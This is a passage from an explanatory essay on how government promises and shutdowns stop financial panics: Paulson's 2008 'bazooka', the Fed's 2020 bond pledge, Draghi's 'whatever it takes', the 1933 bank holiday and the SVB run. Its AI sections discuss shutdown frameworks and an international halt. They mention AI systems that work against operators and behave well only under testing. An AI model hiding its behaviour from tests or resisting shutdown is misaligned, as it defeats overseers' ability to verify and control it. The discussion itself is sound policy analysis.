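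Depositors must also believe the promise. Suppose one of them expects so many others to run that waiting will bring nothing unless the government pays. A promise of $1.30 is worth more to her on average than the $1.28 from running only if she thinks the chance of payment is above 98 percent. A promise of $1.81 would be enough if she thought the chance was above about 71 percent, but it could cost the government as much as $39.50.

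### Why creditors might doubt a promise

Creditors have several things to consider when they estimate that chance:

- Capacity: the government must be able to pay in the worst case. A central bank can create its own currency but nobody else's. In September 1992 Britain was trying to hold the pound's value against the German mark, which meant buying pounds with foreign money that could run out. It announced two interest rate rises in one day, from 10 to 15 percent, and gave up that evening.
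- Legal authority: somebody must have the power to pay. In 2008 the Fed needed security for its loans, so it could not simply guarantee the debts of a firm outside banking. Geithner thinks the gap between what officials wanted to do and what they could do was widest in the months before Congress acted that October.
- Willingness: the government must still want to pay when the time comes. After a run, the bank has already sold its investment, and paying depositors will not undo the damage. They have to expect payment anyway, perhaps because the law requires it or because the government will want people to believe its next promise.
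- Clarity: creditors must know whom the promise covers and for how much. A depositor who is unsure whether it covers her may run just in case.

If depositors put each of the four conditions at 90 percent and treat them as independent, the chance that the government pays is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is too low even for the $1.81 promise.

Officials made each promise in the next table during a panic, but how much of it they used varied widely.

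| Promise | Announced limit | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| US support for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, July 2008 | None, until the end of 2009 | $187.5 billion by 2011, under a later agreement |
| US purchases of bank shares, October 2008 | $250 billion | $205 billion |
| European Central Bank (ECB) purchases of government bonds, 2012 | None set in advance | Nothing |
| Fed purchases of corporate bonds, March 2020 | $300 billion, shared with related programmes; later $850 billion | About $15 billion |

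### Paulson's bazooka

In July 2008 the Treasury could lend Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac only $2.25 billion each, under a limit that was decades old. Paulson asked Congress to remove the limit and let him buy their shares. The Senate Banking Committee's *Recent Developments in U.S. Financial Markets and Regulatory Responses to Them* (2010), the record of a hearing on 15 July 2008, gives his reasoning. Senators worried about giving him a blank cheque. He replied that a large facility was less likely to cost taxpayers anything. If people know you have a bazooka, he said, "you may not have to take it out", but if Congress made the facility small enough, its use would become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". He also opposed a legal duty to consult Congress before using the power, because any restriction would make it worth less to investors.

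That day Fannie Mae's shares lost 27 percent and Freddie Mac's 26 percent (Dimsdale, 2008). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*, both stocks had fallen by about 60 percent in a week. Congress granted the unlimited power at the end of July, and on 7 September the government took control of both companies. The Treasury initially pledged up to $100 billion to each.

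Paulson had the capacity and, once Congress had voted, the legal authority, but his promise was less clear. He told the senators that he had no immediate plans to use the money and that any investment would be at the Treasury's discretion, on terms still to be agreed. Investors in the companies' debt wanted to know whether the government would protect them, and the new law did not explicitly commit it to doing so.

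The larger problem was that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were probably insolvent. By mid-2008 their capital equaled only about 1 percent of the mortgage risk they carried, and house prices were still falling. Suppose half the borrowers of Diamond's bank default, so that its investment is worth $100 however long it waits. Even if only 25 people withdraw early, the other 75 share the remaining $68, or 91 cents each, and the government has to add $29.50 to bring them up to $1.30 each. The guarantee still prevents a run, but the government is now certain to pay.

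The fall in the companies' shares is a poor measure of whether creditors believed Paulson. A rescue can pay creditors in full and leave shareholders with almost nothing, so shareholders who expected one had good reason to sell. The companies kept paying their creditors, but Paulson had to use the power he had hoped would be enough just to have.

### Prices that rose before the Fed bought anything

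A promise had a better chance of working in the corporate bond market of March 2020. Investment-grade bonds, issued by companies that rating agencies consider fairly safe, lost about 20 percent of their value, roughly as much as shares did in the first three weeks of the month. Haddad, Moreira and Muir, in *When Selling Becomes Viral*, show that fear of default explains little of this loss. Google, for example, had nearly $120 billion in cash. The extra interest that investors demanded on one of its bonds rose from about 0.25 to 1.5 percentage points, while the price of insurance against a Google default barely moved. If investment-grade bonds had followed the price of default insurance, they would have lost only about 6 percent. Investors seem to have been selling sound bonds because they needed cash.

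At 8 a.m. on Monday 23 March the Fed announced that it would buy investment-grade corporate bonds. Haddad and colleagues measured the effect using exchange-traded funds, which hold many bonds but trade like a single share. They recorded prices every ten minutes and compared Friday's last price with Monday's first. They did the same for 9 April, when the Fed enlarged the programme and extended it to some riskier, high-yield bonds.

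| Fund | Change on 23 March | Change on 9 April |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | +6% | +3%, and +4.7% by the close |
| Short-term investment-grade bonds | +6% | About +1% |
| High-yield bonds | Almost none | +6% |
| Shares | Almost none | About +1% |
| US government bonds | Almost none | Almost none |

In both cases, the bonds the Fed had just promised to buy for the first time rose the most. The effect on investment-grade bonds on 23 March was about 5 percent, according to a separate calculation from daily returns that removes the usual influence of shares and government bonds.

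The Fed bought no bond funds until 12 May and no individual corporate bonds until 16 June. The fund purchases themselves had no measurable effect on prices, and neither did its 17 March decision to lend to securities dealers, who might have been expected to use the money to buy bonds.

### What investors expected in a worse crisis

The announcement of 23 March raised the value of investment-grade bonds by at least $500 billion, yet the Fed eventually bought only about $15 billion of corporate debt. Haddad, Moreira and Muir argue in *Whatever It Takes?* (2023) that investors were responding to what they thought the Fed would do if the crisis got worse.

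They tested this with options on the largest investment-grade fund. A put option pays its owner if the fund's price falls below a set level, so the prices of puts at different levels show roughly how likely investors think each outcome is. The researchers worked out these probabilities for three months ahead, once with option prices from Friday 20 March and once with prices from after the announcement. They then matched equally bad outcomes in the two sets. Suppose investors first saw a one in five chance of a price below $80, and afterwards a one in five chance of a price below $92. They must then have expected the Fed to raise the price by 15 percent in that outcome. (These two prices are invented.)

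| Change in bond prices without the Fed | Expected rise due to the Fed | Implied purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Down 30% | 35% | $500 billion |
| No change | About 6% | $80 billion |
| Up 10% | 1% | $16 billion |

The markets recovered, and the Fed's purchases ended up near the low end of its planned range. Its chair, Jerome Powell, had told Congress in June 2020 that he expected this because markets were working well. Haddad and colleagues attribute 53 percent of the initial price rise to the extra support that investors expected if things went badly.

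The last column is much less certain than the rest. It assumes that buying 1 percent of the market raises prices by 5 percent, the top of the range in earlier research. If prices rose by only 1 percent, investors would have had to expect purchases of about $2.5 trillion in the worst case, several times the Fed's announced limit. The method also assumes that the announcement did not make investors less afraid of risk. The calm in shares and high-yield bonds that day supports this. Allowing for a change in bond investors' attitudes reduces the estimated support by about a third, but the Fed's expected help is still much larger in bad outcomes.

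### October 2008 and the euro crisis

The October 2008 package combined purchases of bank shares with a guarantee of new bank debt. In the December 2008 draft of *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2008) estimated that the package added $109 billion to the value of claims on the banks but cost taxpayers $112 billion to $135 billion, so it created no value. Of the alternatives they compared, only Paulson's original plan would have cost taxpayers more. The version published in 2010 put the gain at $130 billion and the cost at $21 billion to $44 billion, a net benefit of $86 billion to $109 billion.

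The revision mainly changed the figure for the plan's cost, which is hard to estimate because it depends on what the Treasury's new shares were worth and how likely the government was to pay out on the guarantee. The finding that bank shares and debt rose in value is more certain than any conclusion about whether the plan was worth its cost.

Option prices suggest that a promise of further help accounted for much of the rise in bank shares. Haddad and colleagues estimate that investors expected the government to lift the shares by 40 percent if they would otherwise have halved, but by less than 10 percent if they would otherwise have risen by half. The extra help expected in bad outcomes explains 46 percent of the market's response. Even so, Citigroup soon needed more capital, and the panic did not end until the following spring.

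The euro area faced a different kind of run in 2012. Investors feared that Spain and Italy might be unable to pay their debts or might leave the euro, so they demanded higher interest, which made the debts harder to pay. On 26 July, ECB president Mario Draghi said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. That remark alone lowered government borrowing costs across Europe, according to Simon Business School's *Promises Policy*. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from over 7 percent in late July to just over 5 percent at the end of the year.

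Draghi had no finished plan when he spoke. On 2 August he outlined a programme to buy government bonds, and on 6 September the ECB published the main terms. The ECB would set no limit on its purchases in advance, but it would help only countries that accepted conditions on their economic policies. It has never bought a bond under this programme.

The details seem to have made the pledge more convincing. Expectations of extra help in bad outcomes explain 9 percent of the market's response to the speech, compared with 37 percent on 2 August and 20 percent on 6 September. This is weaker evidence than the American figures, because Haddad and colleagues had no options on Spanish or Italian bonds and used options on European shares instead.

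The ECB could create as many euros as it needed, but its legal authority to run the programme was less certain. Opponents in Germany argued that the programme amounted to illegal financing of governments, and the EU's highest court did not uphold it until June 2015. Investors evidently thought a legal challenge was unlikely to succeed or would take too long to matter.

### Same-day news, forgotten failures and the next rescue

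On 23 March 2020 the Fed also removed the limit on its purchases of government bonds, announced loans against bundles of consumer and business debt, and extended its help for city and state borrowers. Congress was close to agreeing on a huge relief package. The 6 percent rise could therefore partly reflect other news, especially as it covers a whole weekend.

But most of that news should also have helped shares and high-yield bonds, which hardly moved. The new programme favoured bonds with less than five years to run, and their yields fell by more than 2 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 for the broader fund. An index of default insurance, which was already trading before 8 a.m., stayed level until the announcement and then fell sharply. These facts make it very likely that the bond programme caused most of the rise, though the exact share is uncertain.

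A stronger objection is that people may remember mainly the promises that worked. Haddad and colleagues studied 11 announcements besides that of 23 March 2020 and found that investors' expectations of help in bad outcomes explained about 20 percent of the market response on average, ranging from 2 to 46 percent. But they picked the European cases because earlier research had shown that those announcements moved markets. Counting failures such as Paulson's bazooka and Britain's defence of the pound would lower the success rate, as would counting any promises that markets ignored and researchers never studied. The evidence is enough to show that a promise can stop a panic, but too selective to estimate how often one will.

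A successful promise can also lead investors to expect a rescue next time. Before April 2020, when option prices showed growing fear of a crash in shares, they usually showed growing fear of a crash in corporate bonds too. After the Fed's intervention, that link disappeared. Companies also issued unusually large amounts of investment-grade debt. The Fed wanted some of this borrowing because firms needed cash to survive the pandemic, so it does not prove that lenders had become careless. Bernanke and colleagues would accept some carelessness to avoid a collapse.

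Still, the amount the Fed spent understates the cost of its promise. If investors saw a one in five chance that the Fed would buy $450 billion of bonds, 30 times the $15 billion it did buy, they expected purchases of about $100 billion on average (0.2 × $450 billion + 0.8 × $15 billion). Dividing the rise in bond prices by $15 billion makes the programme look far more effective than it was.

Later promises, by contrast, can seem less effective than they are. American, British and European announcements of bond purchases moved interest rates less and less as programmes continued. Haddad and colleagues think this happened because investors had come to expect the purchases, rather than because the tool was becoming less effective. In March 2020 the Fed's announcements about US government bonds had little effect on their prices, even though the market was in serious trouble and the purchases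 were huge. That same month, the Bank of Canada announced its first large bond-buying programme, and the Canadian government's borrowing costs fell.

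## The 1933 bank holiday and the idea of stopping a whole system

In 2020 the Federal Reserve could calm markets with an announcement because investors believed it would pay. In March 1933 the United States had no federal deposit insurance, and thousands of its banks had failed in the previous three years. President Roosevelt therefore closed every bank in the country first and made his promise to depositors a week later, when he could back it.

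### From Michigan to a national closure

On 14 February 1933 the governor of Michigan closed all the state's banks to prevent the failure of one Detroit bank. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, describes how this set off a national panic, as depositors elsewhere took the closure as proof that banks were unsafe. Between 8 February and 8 March the public's cash holdings rose from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. By the evening of 4 March, the Associated Press, which included the District of Columbia in its count, listed 28 states where the banks had shut and 10 where some or most had. In the other 11, depositors could withdraw only a small part of their money.

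When one state closed its banks, depositors in neighboring states had a reason to rush to withdraw their money. A national closure would avoid this because no bank would be open for them to withdraw from.

Officials under the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover, had already drafted such an order. It relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law that let the president regulate foreign exchange and the hoarding of gold and currency. Coates writes in *The Secret Life of Statutes* that Hoover's attorney general thought the legal case rested on a "shoe string". Hoover feared that the incoming Congress would overturn the order, so he did not issue it.

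Roosevelt took office on 4 March and closed the banks at 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March, using a proclamation based on the earlier drafts. *Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933) prohibited banks from paying out deposits, making loans or doing any other business until the end of Thursday, but let the Treasury Secretary permit exceptions.

That Thursday, Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act and Roosevelt signed it, all within nine hours. The House debated it for forty minutes, and the Senate approved it by 73 votes to 7 before anyone had printed copies. The Act approved the closure retroactively. It also extended the 1917 law to any national emergency the president declared, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) explains. Later presidents used this power to impose sanctions on foreign countries. In 1977 Congress limited the 1917 law to wartime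 and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to replace it in peacetime. The bank closure therefore led to one of the laws that American officials might now stretch to cover an AI emergency.

### Sorting about 18,000 banks

Roosevelt extended the closure that night while officials decided which banks could reopen. Dighe, in *Saving Private Capitalism*, describes three classes:

- Class A banks were sound and could reopen at once.
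- Class B banks were doubtful and could reopen only with restrictions, new capital or both.
- Class C banks were insolvent and had to stay closed unless a government-appointed manager could reorganise them.

The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to classify nearly 7,000 banks in a few days, and state authorities had to deal with another 11,000. Examiners normally visited a bank twice a year, so many of their reports were out of date. In Philadelphia, the head of the regional Reserve Bank had 800 reports to read over a weekend. Instead, he met a leading local banker, and they listed the banks they thought were sound.

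The head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank opposed reopening Bank of America, which had 410 branches. Treasury Secretary William Woodin asked him whether he would take responsibility for keeping it closed, and the bank reopened because he would not.

On Sunday 12 March, Roosevelt explained the plan on the radio to about 60 million people. Sound banks in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank would reopen on Monday, those in about 250 other cities on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. He told listeners that a bank might still be sound even if it did not open in the first few days, and that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress.

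By 15 March about half of all banks, holding 90 percent of bank assets, had reopened. Another quarter could open with limits on withdrawals, a fifth had to reorganise first, and 5 percent would close for good.

### Why depositors brought their money back

On Monday people stood in line to deposit cash. By the end of March they had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the increase in cash holdings since 8 February. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, the Dow Jones index rose 15.34 percent.

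Silber checked whether this could have been an ordinary fluctuation. The index typically moved about 2.5 percent in a day that winter, so a typical move over the eight trading days since the last session would have been about 7 percent (2.48 × √8). The actual rise was twice that, and a move that large would happen by chance only about one time in 25. But the rise may have had other causes. Newspapers also credited Roosevelt's plan to cut federal spending, and some economic historians think the later fall in the dollar did more for share prices that year.

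Silber attributes the public's trust to an implied guarantee. He thinks only the financially naive could have believed that officials had properly examined thousands of banks in a week. The Act let the Reserve Banks issue new currency against a bank's ordinary assets, so a reopened bank could pay everyone who asked. A cautious Reserve Bank might still have refused to lend against risky assets, so on 11 March Woodin sent the New York Fed a telegram in which Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. The public did not know about the telegram, but the *New York Times* reported that bankers saw the new law as a moral guarantee of deposits in every reopened bank.

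Dighe replies that even the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week* did not question the review. He also doubts that printing more money would reassure depositors who feared their bank was insolvent.

The two explanations fit together, because a guarantee needs a list of the banks it covers and the review produced one. The government would bear most of the loss if the list was wrong, and it often was. In September 1933 the head of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender, told a meeting of bankers that half the banks represented there were insolvent. His agency eventually invested $1.17 billion in 6,105 banks. The review only had to be believable in March, because the government could repair its mistakes with money afterwards.

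### What the closure cost

Many workers could not cash their paychecks, and most money orders had a limit of $100. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* reports that 28 people in a Bronx traffic court spent a day in custody rather than use their cash to pay fines of $2 to $5. Most people took the closure calmly, helped by shops that sold household goods on credit.

The disruption lasted longer in small towns, some of which had no bank for months. The president of the large retailer Sears, Roebuck warned that rural business could remain paralysed. On 12 April, 4,215 banks with nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed. Jabaily says about 4,000 never reopened, but that number is probably too high, because Dighe's figures show about 1,600 more banks in business at the end of the year than in April.

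### Market halts that end by the clock

The bank holiday worked in three steps. The government closed every bank, sorted the safe ones from the unsafe, and reopened banks using a test that people believed. Michigan had closed its banks without a credible way to sort or reopen them.

A stock market circuit breaker also stops a whole system, but it does not need the other parts of the bank holiday. Under American rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, and they halted trading four times in March 2020.

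| | Bank holiday | Stock market circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what starts it | The president | A set fall in prices |
| Length | A week for most large banks, months for many small ones | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day |
| Sorting | Officials classify each bank | None |
| Restart | A government licence | The clock |

A fixed time limit is enough for a trading halt because the halt only has to give investors time to read the news and find cash. If shares are still overpriced, they can fall further after trading resumes.

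Even a short halt can cause the rush it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January trading ended less than half an hour after it began. Many investors probably sold early because they feared being unable to sell later, much as depositors outside Michigan had hurried to their banks. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

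### Automatic and deliberate shutdowns of AI

Gruetzemacher would use automatic breakers for accidents involving many AI agents. Cutting the links between the agents stops the harmful behaviour, so the systems can return to service fairly quickly. He suggests restarting them in a "safe mode" for checks, which resembles letting a bank in doubtful condition open with limits on withdrawals. If the breaker fails, the systems should stay disconnected.

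An AI system that works against its operators could adapt to an automatic rule, so for these cases he proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity. More senior officials would approve the more drastic steps, and responders would keep each step in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

He also divides incidents into three classes, according to how much responders would have to shut down.

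| Class | Largest shutdown | Likely harm from the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre | Mostly local |
| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the internet, or robots | Severe economic damage and broken supply chains |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Loss of food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

Under his rule, responders should move up a class only when the incident threatens roughly as much harm as the shutdown would cause. Automatic breakers are therefore a poor choice for Class 2, where a shutdown triggered by a false alarm would be a catastrophe.

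Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift a shutdown before removing the threat, they return to where they started. But he leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so it does not explain how they would know the threat was gone. He covers the first part of the 1933 sequence in detail and says much less about the other two.

### A proposal for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. MIRI's *Summary* distinguishes an "off switch" from a "halt". The off switch is the equipment, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and check for secret ones. A halt is a long ban on developing the most advanced systems. MIRI argues that governments should start building the switch before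 they agree on whether to use it, because the work could take years. A disaster might then lead to a short pause, giving governments time to arrange a longer one.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty for MIRI that the United States and China would lead. It limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train a model:

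- up to 10²² operations, no approval;
- from 10²² to 10²⁴, approval and monitoring;
- above 10²⁴, a ban.

The treaty would require owners to keep any group of AI chips worth more than about $500,000 at 2025 prices in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research, because better methods have reduced the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be trained without exceeding the treaty's limit in a little over two years.

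This halt would stop AI development but, unlike the bank holiday, let people keep using existing systems. That makes it much less disruptive, but it would not stop a dangerous model that was already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would require more invasive controls. They also accept that their plan would give up some benefits of AI and that governments do not yet have the political will for it. Their case for the halt depends heavily on a risk of extinction about which experts disagree sharply.

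The halt could last for decades, and the conditions for ending it are loosely defined. They may include years of success in solving safety problems, wide agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

### The missing test for restarting

Even if officials could legally order a stop and every company obeyed, officials would still need a way to decide which AI systems could go back into use. MIRI says researchers are far from being able to test reliably whether a model's goals are safe, partly because a model can behave well during tests but not otherwise.

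A rough test was good enough in 1933 because depositors' trust helped make the banks safe and public money covered many of the mistakes. Public trust does not make an AI system safe, and money may not repair the damage if officials clear an unsafe one.

Restarting in stages would help more with accidents than with a system that hides what it is doing. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a fault remains, and they restart a few systems for a day. If an accidental fault would show itself 95 percent of the time, a quiet day lowers the chance that it remains to about 2 percent. If a hostile system would reveal itself only 20 percent of the time, a quiet day lowers the chance only to about 26 percent. (These figures are invented.)

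Officials would also face the kind of pressure that led to Bank of America's reopening, because each day of closure would harm people who knew whom to blame. They could reduce that pressure by deciding beforehand which services should return first, what evidence each one needs and who will judge it. Planning this early would stop people from inventing a weaker test during a shutdown, though it would not produce a reliable one.

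### Dependence on AI and the price of a pause

Without a restart test, nobody can say how long a general stop would last, and its cost per day is likely to grow as more services depend on AI. Suppose a stop would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if the danger is real. The table uses invented costs to show how likely the danger must be for a stop to be worthwhile.

| Cost of the stop | Lasts 7 days | Lasts 30 days |
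|---|---|---|
| $10 billion a day | 7% | 30% |
| $30 billion a day | 21% | 90% |

If the daily cost triples and the stop lasts a month instead of a week, officials need to be almost certain of the danger before they act. The real figures could be worse, because a hospital or food distributor that manages for a day may not manage for a month.

This objection is strongest against shutting down all AI at once, and much weaker against isolating one model or pausing the training of new ones. It is also partly a reason to prepare. Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medical supplies and power more resilient, because leaders are more likely to approve a shutdown if they know people can survive it. Organisations can also test how much they depend on AI. For example, a hospital could work for a day without its AI tools while staff who remember the older methods are still there to help.

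## The run on Silicon Valley Bank and the weekend response of March 2023

Roosevelt kept the banks closed for a week while officials decided which ones to reopen. In March 2023 American officials had one weekend to deal with the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and the bank's managers had less than two days to find cash. Most of the tools that might have helped SVB already existed, but none of them delivered money in time.

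SVB took deposits from technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. *Lender of Last Resort* (Scott and Kortje, 2025) describes how the bank put much of this money into long-term bonds that paid low fixed rates. The Federal Reserve then raised interest rates by about 4.5 percentage points, and the market value of older bonds fell. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth $76.2 billion, $15.1 billion less than its accounts showed. Accounting rules let SVB leave this loss out of its accounts as long as it sold none of these bonds, but the loss was nearly as large as the bank's capital of about $16 billion.

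Deposit insurance did not cover 94 percent of SVB's deposits, because most customers had far more than the $250,000 limit. Fed supervisors had warned the bank for years about its exposure to interest rates, but staff did not take the issue to the Fed's board until mid-February 2023. In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed both SVB's managers and its own supervisors for missing some weaknesses and doing too little about others.

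### From the announcement to the closure

The Federal Reserve's review does not cover events after 8 March, so the timeline relies on testimony, regulators' orders and press reports.

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March, evening | SVB announces that it has sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wants to raise $2.25 billion by selling shares |
| Thursday 9 March, late morning | Withdrawals accelerate |
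| About noon | SVB seeks an emergency loan; the Fed's board learns of the run |
| 4 p.m. | The Fed's deadline for receiving collateral passes |
| Evening | SVB tells the FDIC about the run |
| Overnight | SVB tells supervisors that it expects to lose another $100 billion on Friday |
| Friday 10 March, 8:15 a.m. | California's bank regulator closes SVB |
| Sunday 12 March, afternoon | New York's regulator closes Signature Bank |
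| 3:15 p.m. | The government guarantees all deposits at both banks |
| Monday 13 March | Both banks open under FDIC control |

Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on Thursday, a quarter of SVB's deposits, and the bank ended the day about $1 billion overdrawn. Fox Business' *How the last-ditch effort to save Silicon Valley Bank failed* reports that SVB first asked the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco, a government-sponsored lender to banks, for $20 billion. That lender has to borrow the money it lends, and by midday it was too late to raise that much. It offered a smaller loan, which SVB turned down.

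SVB then tried to borrow from the Fed, but it had only about $5.3 billion of collateral ready there. It asked the Home Loan Bank to send the Fed another $20 billion of collateral, but the Home Loan Bank first had to work out how much to keep against SVB's existing loans. SVB also asked BNY Mellon, which held some of its securities, to send the Fed $20 billion of them. SVB had missed BNY Mellon's daily cut-off, so the two chief executives agreed an extension by phone. The Fed wanted a test trade before the real transfer, and it did not extend its 4 p.m. deadline. The transfer arrived on Friday morning, too late to help.

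Scott and Kortje suggest that the Fed's board may have heard about the run too late to arrange an extension of the Fed's hours. The Fed did extend them for Signature, so the deadline was not a fixed technical limit.

An extension might not have saved SVB. If the $42 billion was withdrawn evenly over a ten-hour day, the bank was losing $4.2 billion an hour, and a $20 billion loan would have lasted less than five hours. At the pace of withdrawals SVB expected on Friday, the loan would have lasted two hours.

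Scott and Kortje think the Fed should have been willing to lend much more because SVB was solvent. They estimate that SVB needed about $101 billion, and it had roughly $150 billion of long-term bonds and loans, some already pledged. But its solvency was doubtful. After the loss on its bonds, SVB had about $1 billion of capital left, so a fall of little more than 1 percent in the value of its loans would have wiped out that capital. A buyer later paid $16.5 billion less for the loans than their value in SVB's accounts, although buyers usually expect a discount in a forced sale. California's regulator cited insolvency as well as a lack of cash.

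### The systemic risk exception

The FDIC normally tries to sell a failed bank over a weekend. S&P Global reports that the FDIC received two bids for SVB, only one of them valid. Kitco's *US bank regulators say system sound, rules need review* (2023) explains that accepting that bid would have cost the FDIC more than selling off the bank's assets. The law requires the FDIC to choose the cheapest option for its insurance fund.

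Signature Bank, which served many cryptocurrency firms, lost a fifth of its deposits on Friday. The Fed lent it money but refused to accept some of Signature's loans as collateral, because foreign investors had stakes in the borrowers. By Sunday afternoon Signature owed customers $7.9 billion in withdrawals and had $3 billion to pay them.

When the FDIC resolves a failed bank by the cheapest method, depositors above the insurance limit can lose money. The systemic risk exception lets the FDIC protect them. At least two-thirds of the Fed's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's must recommend using it, and the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the president, must decide that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. On Sunday they approved the exception for SVB and Signature. The FDIC estimates that protecting those depositors cost $16.3 billion, which it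 is recovering through a special charge on banks.

In 2008 officials had used the same exception to guarantee new debt from banks that were still open. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 then limited it to banks that had already failed, so officials could not have used it on Thursday to stop the run on SVB. With the exception in place, the FDIC had more freedom to consider offers, and it received 27 bids from 18 bidders. It announced a sale to First Citizens Bank on 27 March.

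### Lending against a bond at its face value

On Sunday the Fed also created the Bank Term Funding Program under Section 13(3). The program lent to banks for up to a year against government-backed bonds, valuing each bond at face value instead of market price. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) notes that a bank could pledge only bonds it had owned before 12 March, so it could not buy cheap bonds and borrow their face value.

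Suppose a bank owns a bond with a face value of $100 million that pays 1.5 percent a year for ten more years. If similar new bonds pay 4 percent, this one will sell for about $80 million. If depositors want $90 million today, selling the bond will leave the bank about $10 million short.

| What the bank does | Cash it gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the bond | $80 million | It is $10 million short and has to record a $20 million loss |
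| Borrows against the market price | At most $80 million | It is at least $10 million short |
| Borrows against the face value | $100 million | It can pay everyone |

The loan only postpones the loss. At 4.5 percent interest, the bank pays $4.5 million a year on the loan and earns $1.5 million from the bond. If interest rates stay the same, the bond will be worth about $81 million when the loan falls due. If the bank fails, the Fed has $80 million of collateral for a $100 million loan. To cover such losses, the Treasury pledged up to $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, the currency fund it had used in 2008.

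For SVB, this method would have raised perhaps $15 billion more than borrowing against market prices, far less than it needed for Friday.

The new programme supplied little of the cash that banks borrowed in the first week. Banks had borrowed $11.9 billion from it by 15 March. By then, loans from the discount window, the Fed's regular lending facility for banks, had risen from $4.6 billion to $152.9 billion, according to the Richmond Fed. The programme may have calmed people who never used it, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the deposit guarantee announced at the same time.

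### Twenty-two runs in the payment records

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments between banks. For each of 663 banks, they calculated the normal daily net flow of payments over the previous year and its usual variation. They counted a bank as having a run if its net outflow between 9 and 14 March was more than five standard deviations beyond normal, and they excluded banks whose flows had swung that much before.

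Payment data show runs at 22 banks, not counting SVB's run on Thursday. Five banks had runs on Friday and 19 on Monday, including two on both days. The amount of money leaving these banks more than tripled, but the number of payments rose by only about 20 percent, so a few large depositors caused most of the outflow. At Signature, 1,600 withdrawals totaled $18.6 billion, an average of $11.6 million each. A separate system that handles most household payments showed hardly any sign of a run.

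Most of Friday's outflows came after the FDIC announced SVB's failure. Closing one bank seems to have alarmed depositors elsewhere, much as Michigan's closures did in 1933. Monday's runs happened after the government had guaranteed deposits at SVB and Signature, but the guarantee did not formally cover any other bank. Payments continued throughout Monday, so they were not just orders that customers had placed over the weekend. The runs stopped on Tuesday, but the study cannot show how much worse they would have been without Sunday's measures.

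Officials would have struggled to predict which banks would face runs next. The 22 banks that had runs held less capital and cash on average, but many weaker banks had no run. Eighteen of the 22 were publicly traded, so a falling share price could alarm all their depositors at once. Nearly all the banks that survived borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which could not help SVB in time.

### Faster than Continental Illinois and Washington Mutual

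| Bank | Share of deposits lost | Time | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, May 1984 | About 30% | About 10 days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual, September 2008 | About 9% | 10 days | 0.9% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 25% | 1 day | 25% |

Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that he had never seen a run of such "extraordinary scale and speed" (Claims Journal, *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress*, 2023). Phones and social media partly explain the run, but Cipriani and colleagues cite research by Jonathan Rose, who points out that electronic transfers had already made fast, large runs possible in 1984.

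SVB's customers were also unusually likely to act together. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes a concentrated network of investors and technology firms that coordinated their withdrawals. Many venture capital firms told the companies they had funded to move their money out. A bank with thousands of unconnected savers would probably lose deposits more slowly, even if all the savers had the same banking app.

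### Preparation since 2023

Several of SVB's problems would have been easy to fix in advance. A bank can move collateral to the Fed and run a test trade before it needs to borrow. In July 2023, US regulators urged banks to arrange and test their access to the discount window, and the Fed later let them request loans online.

In 2025, Scott and Kortje were still calling for instant transfers, longer hours for collateral transfers, and better coordination between the Fed's board and its regional banks. Banks also need a reason to prepare. SVB had not signed up for another Fed facility that lends against government bonds, apparently because joining cost money and earned it no credit from examiners. Bloomberg's May 2026 editorial *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* urged policymakers to stop debating the risk and put safeguards in place.

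Faster lending also has limits. First Republic, another Californian bank, borrowed as much as $109 billion from the discount window and still failed in May 2023. It had time to borrow, but it was paying more interest on its emergency loans than it earned on its assets. Bank Director's *Who's Afraid of the Discount Window?* (2024) concludes that the window probably would not have saved SVB or Signature either.

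### Lending that starts automatically

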